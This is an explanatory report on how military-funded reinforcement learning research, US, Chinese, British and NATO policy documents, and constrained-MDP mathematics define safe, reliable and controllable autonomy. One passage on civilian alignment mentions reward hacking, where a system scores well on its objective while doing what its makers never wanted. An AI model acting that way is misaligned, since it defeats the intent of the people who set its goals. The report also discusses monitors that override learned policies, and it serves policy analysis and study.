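# What safety means in military-funded reinforcement learning and autonomy research

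## Who pays for this research and what it tries to build

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Armed forces want it for jobs that require a long series of quick decisions, such as flying a jet in formation, docking a spacecraft or steering a group of drones. Defence agencies in the United States, China and several other countries pay for this research, and much of it has "safe" in the title, or a similar word such as "constrained", "trusted", "assured" or "reliable". Civilian AI researchers use several of the same words for a problem that only partly overlaps with the military one. The size of the overlap determines how useful the military work is to civilian developers, and affects what rival governments can usefully tell each other about AI safety.

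### One aircraft, trained from nothing

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) wants simulated aircraft that behave less predictably. Fighter pilots do much of their training in simulators, against scripted opponents whose habits they soon learn to exploit. FFI's paper *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small first step, in which one simulated aircraft, the wingman, was trained to hold an assigned position beside another, the lead.

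At each step the program takes in a *state*, a description of its situation. Here the state is four numbers: the course and speed of the point where the wingman ought to be, and the bearing and distance from the wingman to that point. The program then outputs an *action*, in this case a new course and a speed between 100 and 500 metres per second. The simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. Strand and colleagues used a bell curve,

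$$r = e^{-a d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the assigned point in metres and $a = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The reward is 1 at the point itself, about 0.6 a kilometre away and practically nothing at five kilometres. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and the wingman's policy is a small neural network with four inputs, 64 nodes in the middle and two outputs.

The wingman learns to fly formation by trial and error. The computer runs six-minute simulated flights from random starting positions, adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and repeats. For the first 250 or so adjustments, the wingman received almost no reward, and sometimes the two aircraft flew apart until the simulator ended the flight early. The reward then climbed until about the 2,200th adjustment, by which time the wingman had flown 1,290 simulated hours in a little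 over four hours of computing. The finished policy brought the wingman within 250 metres of its assigned point in 7,597 of 9,000 test flights. About half of the other training runs produced a wingman that seemed to have learned nothing.

Training like this on a real jet would go badly, since the unrewarded early phase alone comes to about 140 hours of more or less random flying next to another aircraft. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explains the general problem. A program that learns by trial and error may try any behaviour while learning, and a factory robot arm trained this way could wreck itself or hurt people nearby. Engineers therefore train the policy in simulation and move it to hardware afterwards. It often performs worse there because no simulator matches the world exactly. FFI's simulator leaves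 out gravity and air pressure, and in this experiment the wingman stayed at 5,000 metres while the lead flew in a straight line.

More realistic physics makes the learning harder. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gregory Search, a US Air Force test pilot, describes an environment he built around the flight dynamics of the F-16, a fighter that its designers made unstable to increase its agility. The learning program controlled the stick, throttle and rudder and earned rewards for passing markers along a narrow tunnel. It never learned to reach the far end reliably, though a hand-written controller made of two short equations did so consistently.

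Search also reports the Air Force Test Center's scale of risk, which rates a likelihood of one in ten as high, one in 10,000 as medium and one in ten million as negligible. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million independent trials without a failure. Running that many trials is impractical, which probably explains much of the military interest in proofs and in *run time assurance*, where a separate, checked component monitors the policy and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

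### The funders and the people they fund

In the United States, much of the money comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to attempt things the armed services cannot yet do. The agency explains why it funds safety work in its description of the *Assured Autonomy* programme, where it calls common machine learning techniques "inherently unpredictable" and says they lack the mathematics to guarantee correct behaviour. Engineers have traditionally obtained assurance, meaning documented grounds for believing that a system meets its requirements, through design standards and testing, on the assumption that the system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA wanted engineers to provide provisional assurance at the design stage, then keep monitoring and updating it while the system operates. It planned to publish the resulting tools for commercial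 and defence users.

DARPA also funds research on air combat. Its Air Combat Evolution programme put learned policies in control of a modified F-16. The successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims at "dominant" autonomy for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and later on an uncrewed combat aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI models had flown an F-16 under AIR. Aerospace America reported that a test pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back to land. The aircraft came from VENOM, an Air Force project that fits F-16s with the hardware and software an AI agent needs to fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes pilots monitoring the agents from the cockpit.

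The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) funds outside research and also does its own. One of its teams wrote the air combat software for the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, that software matured over millions of simulated hours before the flight. A smaller group, the Autonomy Capability Team (ACT3) at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, matters more for the meaning of "safe". Kerianne Hobbs leads its safe autonomy work. A biographical note in *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) describes the job as specifying, analysing and bounding learning controllers for aircraft and spacecraft, and intervening when necessary. Hobbs had earlier worked on automatic collision avoidance, according to Castrejon of the laboratory's public affairs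 office. That experience is relevant because a ground collision avoidance system takes the controls from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground, and run time assurance does much the same to a neural network.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) summarises a three-year satellite programme that shows ACT3's approach most clearly. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes each movement of a satellite that is inspecting another satellite. A checking component compares the proposal with a set of limits and either passes it on or changes it. The human operator sets the limits, picks which trained network to use and can override the system with scripted commands. The paper's authors include laboratory staff and employees of three contractors, and the programme also worked with researchers at Stanford and the University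 of California, Irvine. This mix of military, industry and university involvement is common. For example, an AI accelerator run jointly by the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sponsored Search's work.

The US Air Force is a buyer for this work, with reported plans for more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets with far more autonomy than earlier ones. In November, Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy* on a service-wide plan that moves further toward autonomy.

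China's spending is harder to see, and the best public evidence comes from purchase records. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities with long-standing ties to the military, won 114 of them. The seven are Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the state electronics group CETC won 90. Firms that declare no state ownership won 764, more than either state-owned firms or research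 institutions, though their contracts were on average much smaller than those of state-owned firms. One award to Harbin Engineering University was for a model that reassigns tasks within a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles while the swarm keeps formation.

Those figures cover suppliers of anything related to AI, from translation software to logistics, so they are only a rough guide to who studies safe reinforcement learning. They also capture little of the work at the PLA's own academies, the best known of which is the National University of Defense Technology, because an academy can do research for its own service without a contract notice.

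Elsewhere, state institutes tend to do this work, as in Norway. Türkiye has TÜBİTAK SAGE, a government defence research institute, and the Brazilian Air Force has its Institute for Advanced Studies.

### How to recognise a military-funded paper

A paper itself usually shows who funded it. The study by Hamilton and colleagues is a good example because its subject matter is not military. It trained 880 agents to find out how run time assurance affects learning, and the tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock one spacecraft with another. But the acknowledgement lists a Department of Defense graduate fellowship, an AFRL innovation fund, and a research centre for autonomy technology that Wright State University administers. A disclaimer states that the views are not the government's, and a case number, AFRL-2022-0550, records the paper's clearance for public release. The affiliations also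 suggest a military connection: two authors were at Vanderbilt University, one at a contractor, and one, Hobbs, at ACT3. Hobbs also sat on the committee for Hamilton's (2022) doctoral dissertation at Vanderbilt.

Other papers give less evidence of their funding. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) can be identified as military research by its ACT3 affiliations and a case number of the same kind. *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, a report by Li and Castor in MIT's library, can be identified by its stated task alone, which was to predict the outcomes of simulated two-against-two intercepts in support of DARPA's AIR programme. A combat task without a named programme is weaker evidence, because anyone can download an open-source dogfight simulator.

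A paper counts as military-funded here if a defence body paid for it or employs some of the people who did it. This test misses classified work, and a case number on a published paper shows that even open work has gone through a military release review. McFaul and colleagues give the same warning about their Chinese data, which contain no classified documents and so "almost certainly" understate the total. The test also misses a university group that simulates air combat on a civilian science grant, even though an air force might find the result useful. It does include civilian work paid for with defence money, such as a student's research on a graduate fellowship or a general method for keeping a pendulum upright. Funding is therefore evidence of who wanted the work done, but the work's purpose needs separate evidence.

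### Two ideas of safety

Hamilton and colleagues say a system operates safely if it always remains in the set of states where every specified constraint holds. In the docking task, one constraint is a speed limit that decreases as the two spacecraft approach each other. Engineers can test whether a system meets this definition and, under the right conditions, prove that it does. But meeting the definition ensures safety only if someone has specified the right constraints.

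Civilian alignment researchers suspect that nobody can write a full list of rules. Alignment, for them, means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value, even where no rule states it. They worry about reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective by doing something its makers never wanted. A common technique for language models is to learn the reward from human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximises the predicted preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers this technique, reward hacking and the problem of disagreement among the human judges. The Norwegian wingman illustrates the difference. Suppose its designers added limits on altitude and on distance from other aircraft. The policy could respect every limit and still collect full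 reward for holding perfect position on a lead aircraft that was drifting towards a foreign border with its pilot unconscious, whereas a human wingman would understand that holding formation no longer served its purpose.

### What the different kinds of evidence are good for

Official definitions and policies are good evidence of what an armed force asks of its suppliers, but not of what any particular machine does. Mathematical guarantees are stronger evidence because they cover every case that meets their assumptions. But if those assumptions include an incorrect model of the aircraft, the guarantee does not apply to the real one.

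Simulation makes it practical to repeat experiments. This matters because half of FFI's training runs failed, so a single successful run proves little. Hamilton and colleagues re-examined the original code of several published "safe" methods and found comparisons that made the problem easier for the safe method, for example by giving it gentler starting conditions. When they corrected this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Claims from simulation therefore deserve weight roughly in proportion to the number of independent runs behind them and the fairness of the comparison, and even then they hold only for the simulated world.

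Flight tests involve real air and real sensors, but they are few and expensive, they often have a safety pilot aboard, and the public mostly hears about them from the organisations that ran them. Only records of systems in use cover conditions where an enemy is trying to make the machine fail and mistakes kill people, but armed forces seldom release enough of them to show whether the software, the data or the operator was at fault. Funding records and jointly written papers show who pays and who works with whom, but not whether a method works.

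## How official documents define safe, reliable and controllable

American policy on military AI now rests on four adjectives. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the armed services and intelligence agencies to assure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its last pages define the four properties:

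- *Reliability* is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- *Robustness* is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", among them circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.
- *Steerability* is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what comes of it, and to "take corrective action as needed".

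FFI's simulated wingman came within 250 metres of its assigned position in 84 per cent of test flights, beside a lead aircraft that never turned. That figure measures its reliability, and its robustness is how much of the figure would remain if the lead aircraft turned. The wingman is steerable because FFI can retrain it to hold a different position, and it would be controllable if someone watched the flight and could take over. If the lead pilot fell unconscious and the aircraft crossed a border, even a wingman that scored perfectly on all four properties would follow it until the person watching intervened.

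The word "safety" does not occur anywhere in NSPM-11, although the memorandum defines "AI security" and "chain of command". The 2024 memorandum that it rescinds had "safety" in its title. The omission looks deliberate, because whoever drafted NSPM-11 probably had a definition of safety to hand. The memorandum's definitions of reliability and robustness closely follow an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already used in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework also took a definition of safety from that vocabulary: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. However, the memorandum's opening lists precise operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of AI, and older safety rules for weapons remain in place.

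Robustness is a demanding requirement because it covers conditions the designers never planned for, which fall outside the assumptions of any mathematical guarantee. It also favours continuing at the usual level of performance, which could be much worse than stopping if a weapon can no longer determine its location.

Steerability is the memorandum's closest concept to alignment because it concerns what goes on inside the system. Run time assurance does not provide steerability on its own, because the checking component blocks a bad command without changing the network that proposed it. But the definition of steerability takes the objectives as given and includes no test of whether the system interprets them as the person who gave them intended.

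### Who may switch it off

The White House memorandum's passage on assurance also covers suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary has the capability to block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the clause is about capability, a supplier with a remote off-switch would have to remove it, not just promise never to use it. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

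Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the result as closer collaboration with AI companies so long as they comply with Pentagon demands. An armed force would want this for the same reason it would not want a jet that the manufacturer could ground during a war. In civilian practice, though, a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model it hosts can patch or withdraw the model at once, which is one of its main safety measures. Under NSPM-11, the developer needs the government's consent to do so. The definition of controllability does not specify who monitors and corrects a system, but the supplier clause does.

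### Directive 3000.09 and force that nobody intended

Directive 3000.09 has set separate rules for weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still aims to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the same aim from the 2012 version.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a munition that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

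An *unintended engagement* is a use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition therefore protects civilians, friendly troops and anyone else outside the plan, and it measures harm against a human decision. When the decision itself rests on a mistake, the definition becomes hard to apply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a US strike on a girls' school in Iran that reportedly outdated data had labelled a military facility. Whoever approved the strike presumably meant to hit that building and did not mean to hit children. The object was an intended target and the people were not. (The directive may not have applied at all, since it governs weapons, and software that only suggests targets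 to people is arguably something else.)

The directive's entry for *failure* limits how far the military has to go in preventing such cases. Minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the entry rules out never engaging, which would be the safest policy. Pursuing a mission while keeping risk below a limit has the same form as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in safe reinforcement learning. The directive doesn't give a number for the limit, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

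The directive covers safety in the ordinary engineering sense by requiring "system safety" in line with Military Standard 882E. That standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No weapon could meet this definition if it were read literally. The directive's own glossary entry on weapon safety rules adds the word "unintended" before death, injury and damage, which makes the idea usable for weapons.

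The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities, so much of the research in this field falls outside it. For example, neither a neural network that docks two spacecraft nor an unarmed autonomous wingman needs approval under the directive.

### What the tests must show

Department of Defense rules require checks that a weapon meets its specification and suits its purpose (verification and validation), followed by realistic trials. The checks and trials must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against adversaries who adapt to it, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for input. These rules treat stopping as the safe response, which is hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's idea of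 robustness as sustained performance.

Some of the testing rules are especially important for learned policies. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which reinforcement learning often produces. They must confirm that people can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Later changes to the system require new tests to show that critical safety features have not deteriorated. An engineer can often argue that a small edit to conventional software does not affect the rest of the program, but can seldom argue this about retraining a neural network, because retraining can change every weight.

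The directive ties the level of confidence required to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but it doesn't give a number. By Search's calculation, the lowest level on the Air Force's own risk scale requires about 30 million trials without a failure, which suggests why a general rule might avoid specifying one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon be designed to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper, the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons explained that the vagueness is intentional, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function within the weapon. On this reading, a person can exercise judgment hours before the weapon strikes,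 by deciding where, when and against what to activate it.

The phrase does not mean that a human must approve each shot, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a term it found nowhere in department policy. Yet a defence official told NOTUS this year that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That contradicts the directive's central definition, which describes a weapon that needs no further human intervention, and its process for getting such a weapon approved.

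Senators have tried to fill the gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require that operators can supervise a system, intervene, terminate its operation and switch to manual control. It would also require records of how the system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS judged that the draft still does not specify what human judgment would look like. Both accounts seem right, because the draft requires the means to exercise judgment but does not say what operators must know, or how long they must have to think, for their judgment to count.

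### The senior review, the waiver and the overdue revision

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, whether the design leaves room for human judgment, whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they check whether training, interfaces and tests have demonstrated what was accepted as a plan in the first. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms or intended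 targets change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons aimed at equipment.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver lifts the approvals and the checks attached to them, so senior people outside the programme no longer have to examine the evidence and sign off on it. The separate sections on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers.

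Outsiders cannot tell how the review process works in practice, including whether it rejects many weapons or approves them all. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been, or would be, subject to review.

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. There is no public sign that the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the latest version available to the public. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans for a new four-star command for drones and robots, to begin operating by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The department could have revised the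 directive without publishing it, but it cleared both earlier versions for public release.

Judging by the order, the update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Outside proposals focus instead on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition, which would treat the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover a large class of AI that the directive now arguably misses.

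### Assurance that continues after delivery

The directive's reviews happen at fixed moments, but a learning system can change between them. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, used the term *continual assurance* for assurance that engineers keep updating while a system is in service. This assurance covers the system's "safety and functional correctness".

DARPA wanted engineers to build an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence, and to keep it open to revision after delivery. For example, a claim might depend on a camera recognising the edge of a runway, with evidence drawn from daylight images. If a monitor on the aircraft detects at dusk that the camera's images no longer resemble the training data, the evidence no longer supports the claim. The system then has to slow down or hand over to a simpler controller until the claim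 is supported again.

This is also one of the few military definitions that separate safety from correct functioning. A system can do its job correctly and still be unsafe, or fail without causing harm. Engineers still have to define what safe means for each system before a monitor can check it, so continual assurance updates the evidence that a system meets its specification but doesn't improve the specification.

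### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". A translator must pick one, and the choice can make a sentence about accidents read as one about foreign enemies. The official formula calls for AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (safe or secure, reliable, and controllable). China's State Council used it in the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. Xi Jinping repeated it to the Politburo in October 2018, in a sentence that also mentioned the people's interests and national security. Neither text defines the three terms.

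*Kekong*, "controllable", also has two senses. When Chinese officials discuss weapons, it means that people can stop the machine. In technology policy, it often means that foreigners cannot stop the technology from working. The National Security Law of 2015 calls for core information technology that is *anquan kekong*, usually translated "secure and controllable". A related slogan, *zizhu kekong*, refers to chips and software that no foreign supplier can cut off. NSPM-11, the American memorandum, has a supplier clause with a very similar aim, but this clause is separate from the memorandum's definition of controllability.

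The clearest official texts on military AI come from Chinese diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva. Their December 2021 position paper calls on states to improve the safety (or security), reliability and controllability of AI technology, keep weapons under human control, and make sure people can halt them at any time. A 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human involvement throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and *evolves*, meaning it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it and it complies with the law of war.

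The text appears to require a weapon to have all five features before it is unacceptable. If so, the category is close to empty, because few commanders would want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop. The fifth feature, evolution, is still relevant to reinforcement learning. A policy that kept learning in the field might count as evolving, but one that its developers froze after training would not, even if it had learned strange behaviour.

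The People's Liberation Army has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so its engineers have no public procedure for applying the slogan. They do have an older technical term, *anquanxing*, the same word with a suffix that makes it a property of equipment. The 2005 military standard GJB 451A defines it as a product's ability to avoid causing casualties, destruction of the system or serious property loss, or endangering health or the environment. This is very close to the definition in the American Military Standard 882E. A Chinese and an American engineer working on collision avoidance could probably agree on what a safe aircraft is, even as their governments' slogans diverged.

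### British and NATO wording

Britain's Ministry of Defence prefers the term "dependable". Its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", with regular reviews of their performance limits as they learn or move to new settings. More unusually, the human-centricity principle requires the ministry to consider everyone a system affects, and the 2022 policy expressly includes the targets of military action among the people the ministry must treat with respect. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for compliance.

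NATO's six principles, from 2021, closely resemble the American AI principles of 2020, which the Pentagon's directive reproduces. In both, reliability means that an application has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within those uses throughout its life. The American principles call for testing "safety, security, and effectiveness", and NATO's replace effectiveness with robustness. Governability in both includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

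### Obedience or safety

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both criticisms rest on a more basic complaint that "safe", "reliable" and "controllable" describe how well a machine performs and follows commands, and have little to do with whether it is safe for the people near it.

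A commander could order a massacre with a weapon that has the required properties. Reliability would make the massacre more likely to succeed, robustness would let the weapon work in bad weather, and steerability would let the commander train it for the purpose. Controllability would help the victims only if someone else held the controls. Preventing "unintended engagement" would not protect them, because the commander intends to kill them. The safeguards against such an order are the law, the legal review and the people in the chain of command, none of which is a property of the weapon.

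One argument for keeping weapons predictable and under command is that the law of war requires it. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They can't meet either duty unless they know roughly what a weapon will do. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the underlying rule. An unreliable weapon therefore endangers civilians above all. A weapon that evaluated its own orders would be even harder to predict, and there would be no obvious person to hold responsible for a bad decision.

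Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the upcoming revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. In War on the Rocks, a former official from the office that rewrote the directive complained that myths about it were delaying useful weapons. Advocacy groups imagined a basement full of killer robots, the former official wrote, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy banned autonomous weapons.

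The reply is sound but incomplete. Predictability is necessary for lawful use, and much of the harm from a badly trained policy would be unintended. But under the same body of law, soldiers also have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order and to call off an attack when they see that the target is civilian. The directive covers part of the second duty by requiring a weapon to break off when it cannot stay within its commander's intentions. Neither the directive nor the memorandum requires a machine to refuse unlawful orders. That may well be wise, given how badly machines might judge, but as software takes over more of the steps between an order and its effect, fewer people are in a position to refuse.

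The complaint is largely correct about NSPM-11's four terms and about half correct about the directive, which covers bystanders but defines their protection by the attacker's intentions. The British principle on human-centricity shows that a defence ministry can include the affected people in the definition. In nearly every case, the people who judge compliance work for the organisation that wants to use the system.

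| Term | Issued by | Definition in brief | Whom it protects | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | White House | Performs as required under given conditions | Users, and bystanders indirectly | The agency adopting the system |
| Robustness | White House | Keeps up performance, even outside intended conditions | Users and their mission | The agency adopting the system |
| Steerability | White House | People can shape internal behaviour towards given objectives | Whoever sets the objectives | The agency adopting the system |
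| Controllability | White House | People can monitor the system and correct it | Whoever holds the controls, and others if that person acts well | The agency adopting the system |
| Unintended engagement (to be avoided) | Department of Defense | Force against people or things nobody meant to target, including excessive collateral damage | Civilians, friendly forces, other non-targets | Test offices and, for most autonomous weapons, senior reviewers |
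| Appropriate human judgment | Department of Defense | No fixed definition; varies with weapon and setting | Potential targets and bystanders; also keeps commanders answerable | Senior reviewers, unless exempt or waived |
| Continual assurance | DARPA | Safety and correct functioning, argued at design time and rechecked in operation | Anyone the written safety requirements cover | Engineers, with monitors on the system |
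| *Anquan, kekao, kekong* | Chinese government | Safe or secure, reliable, controllable; no official definition of the set | The state and the public, in unstated proportions | No public procedure for weapons |
| Reliability and human-centricity | UK Ministry of Defence | Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure; effects on people considered | Personnel, civilians and targets | A senior officer in each defence organisation |
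| Reliability and governability | NATO | Tested within defined uses; people can switch it off | Users and bystanders | Member states and NATO certification bodies |

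## What the mathematics of constraints guarantees

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to keep the risk of unintended engagements at an acceptable level while the weapon still achieves its mission. Once that level is expressed as a number, a computer can search for a policy that respects it, but developers must also specify how the limit applies. A limit of 5 per cent could apply to the average across all missions or to each type of mission separately, and a stricter limit allows no violation at any moment. Researchers call a policy "safe" if it satisfies any one of these limits, even though it can badly fail another.

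### A budget for violations

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which counts violations. The designer chooses a budget $d$ and looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi \,:\, J_C(\pi) \le d} J_R(\pi),$$

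which earns the most reward among all policies that stay within the budget. Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance can vary, such as the starting position, the weather and what an opponent does.

Suppose FFI's simulated wingman had to stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, and a constraint limited the time it spent closer than that to an average of one second per flight. A wingman that came too close for one second on every flight would meet the constraint. So would one that kept its distance on 99 flights and spent 100 seconds too close on the hundredth.

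A designer who cares about the number of bad flights can instead give each flight a cost of 0 or 1, so that $J_C$ is the probability of a bad flight. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning tended to stall with a signal like this, possibly because it carries so little information. They limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead. If that number is at most 0.05 per flight, then at most 5 per cent of flights can contain an unsafe step, since each bad flight contributes at least one. This limit is stricter than it needs to be, because it can also rule out systems that keep bad flights below 5 per cent. The wingman with one terrible flight in 100 does so easily, but it exceeds a limit of 0.05 unsafe seconds per flight twentyfold.

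### How training sets the price of a violation

Most training methods can maximise a reward but can't handle a separate constraint, so researchers commonly turn the constraint into a price. The function they maximise is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a violation in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price. In its simplest form the update is

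$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the violation rate in the latest batch of trials and $\eta$ is a step size. The price goes up when there are too many violations and down when there are fewer than the budget allows.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between earning reward and staying within limits. In its example, a planner faces one decision in each of two equally likely contexts, A and B, with the same three options in both. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60 per cent of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8, never breaks a limit in context A, and breaks one 10 per cent of the time in context B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

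In this example, the violation budget is 5 per cent, the step size is 0.1, and the policy always picks the best option at the current penalty per violation. When the penalty is zero, it picks the risky plan everywhere, so the violation rate is 60 per cent and each update raises the penalty by 0.055. After seven updates the penalty is 0.385. The risky plan is now worth $1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.385 = 0.77$, less than the 0.8 of the cautious plan in context A, so the policy switches to the cautious plan there. In context B the cautious plan also carries some risk and is still slightly worse than the risky one. The overall violation rate is now 30 per cent, and one more update raises the penalty to 0.41, at which the cautious plan is better in both contexts. The violation rate is then exactly 5 per cent and the penalty stops changing.

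In practice, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the violation rate, and the policy adapts slowly. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that the method ensures safety only once training has converged, and that the main difficulty is choosing and adjusting the multiplier. In Bagci and colleagues' air strike simulations, the multiplier was still rising when training ended. A fixed penalty avoids the adjustment, but someone has to guess its size. Mestres and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their own method for a squatting humanoid robot, but that the right size varied greatly from task to task.

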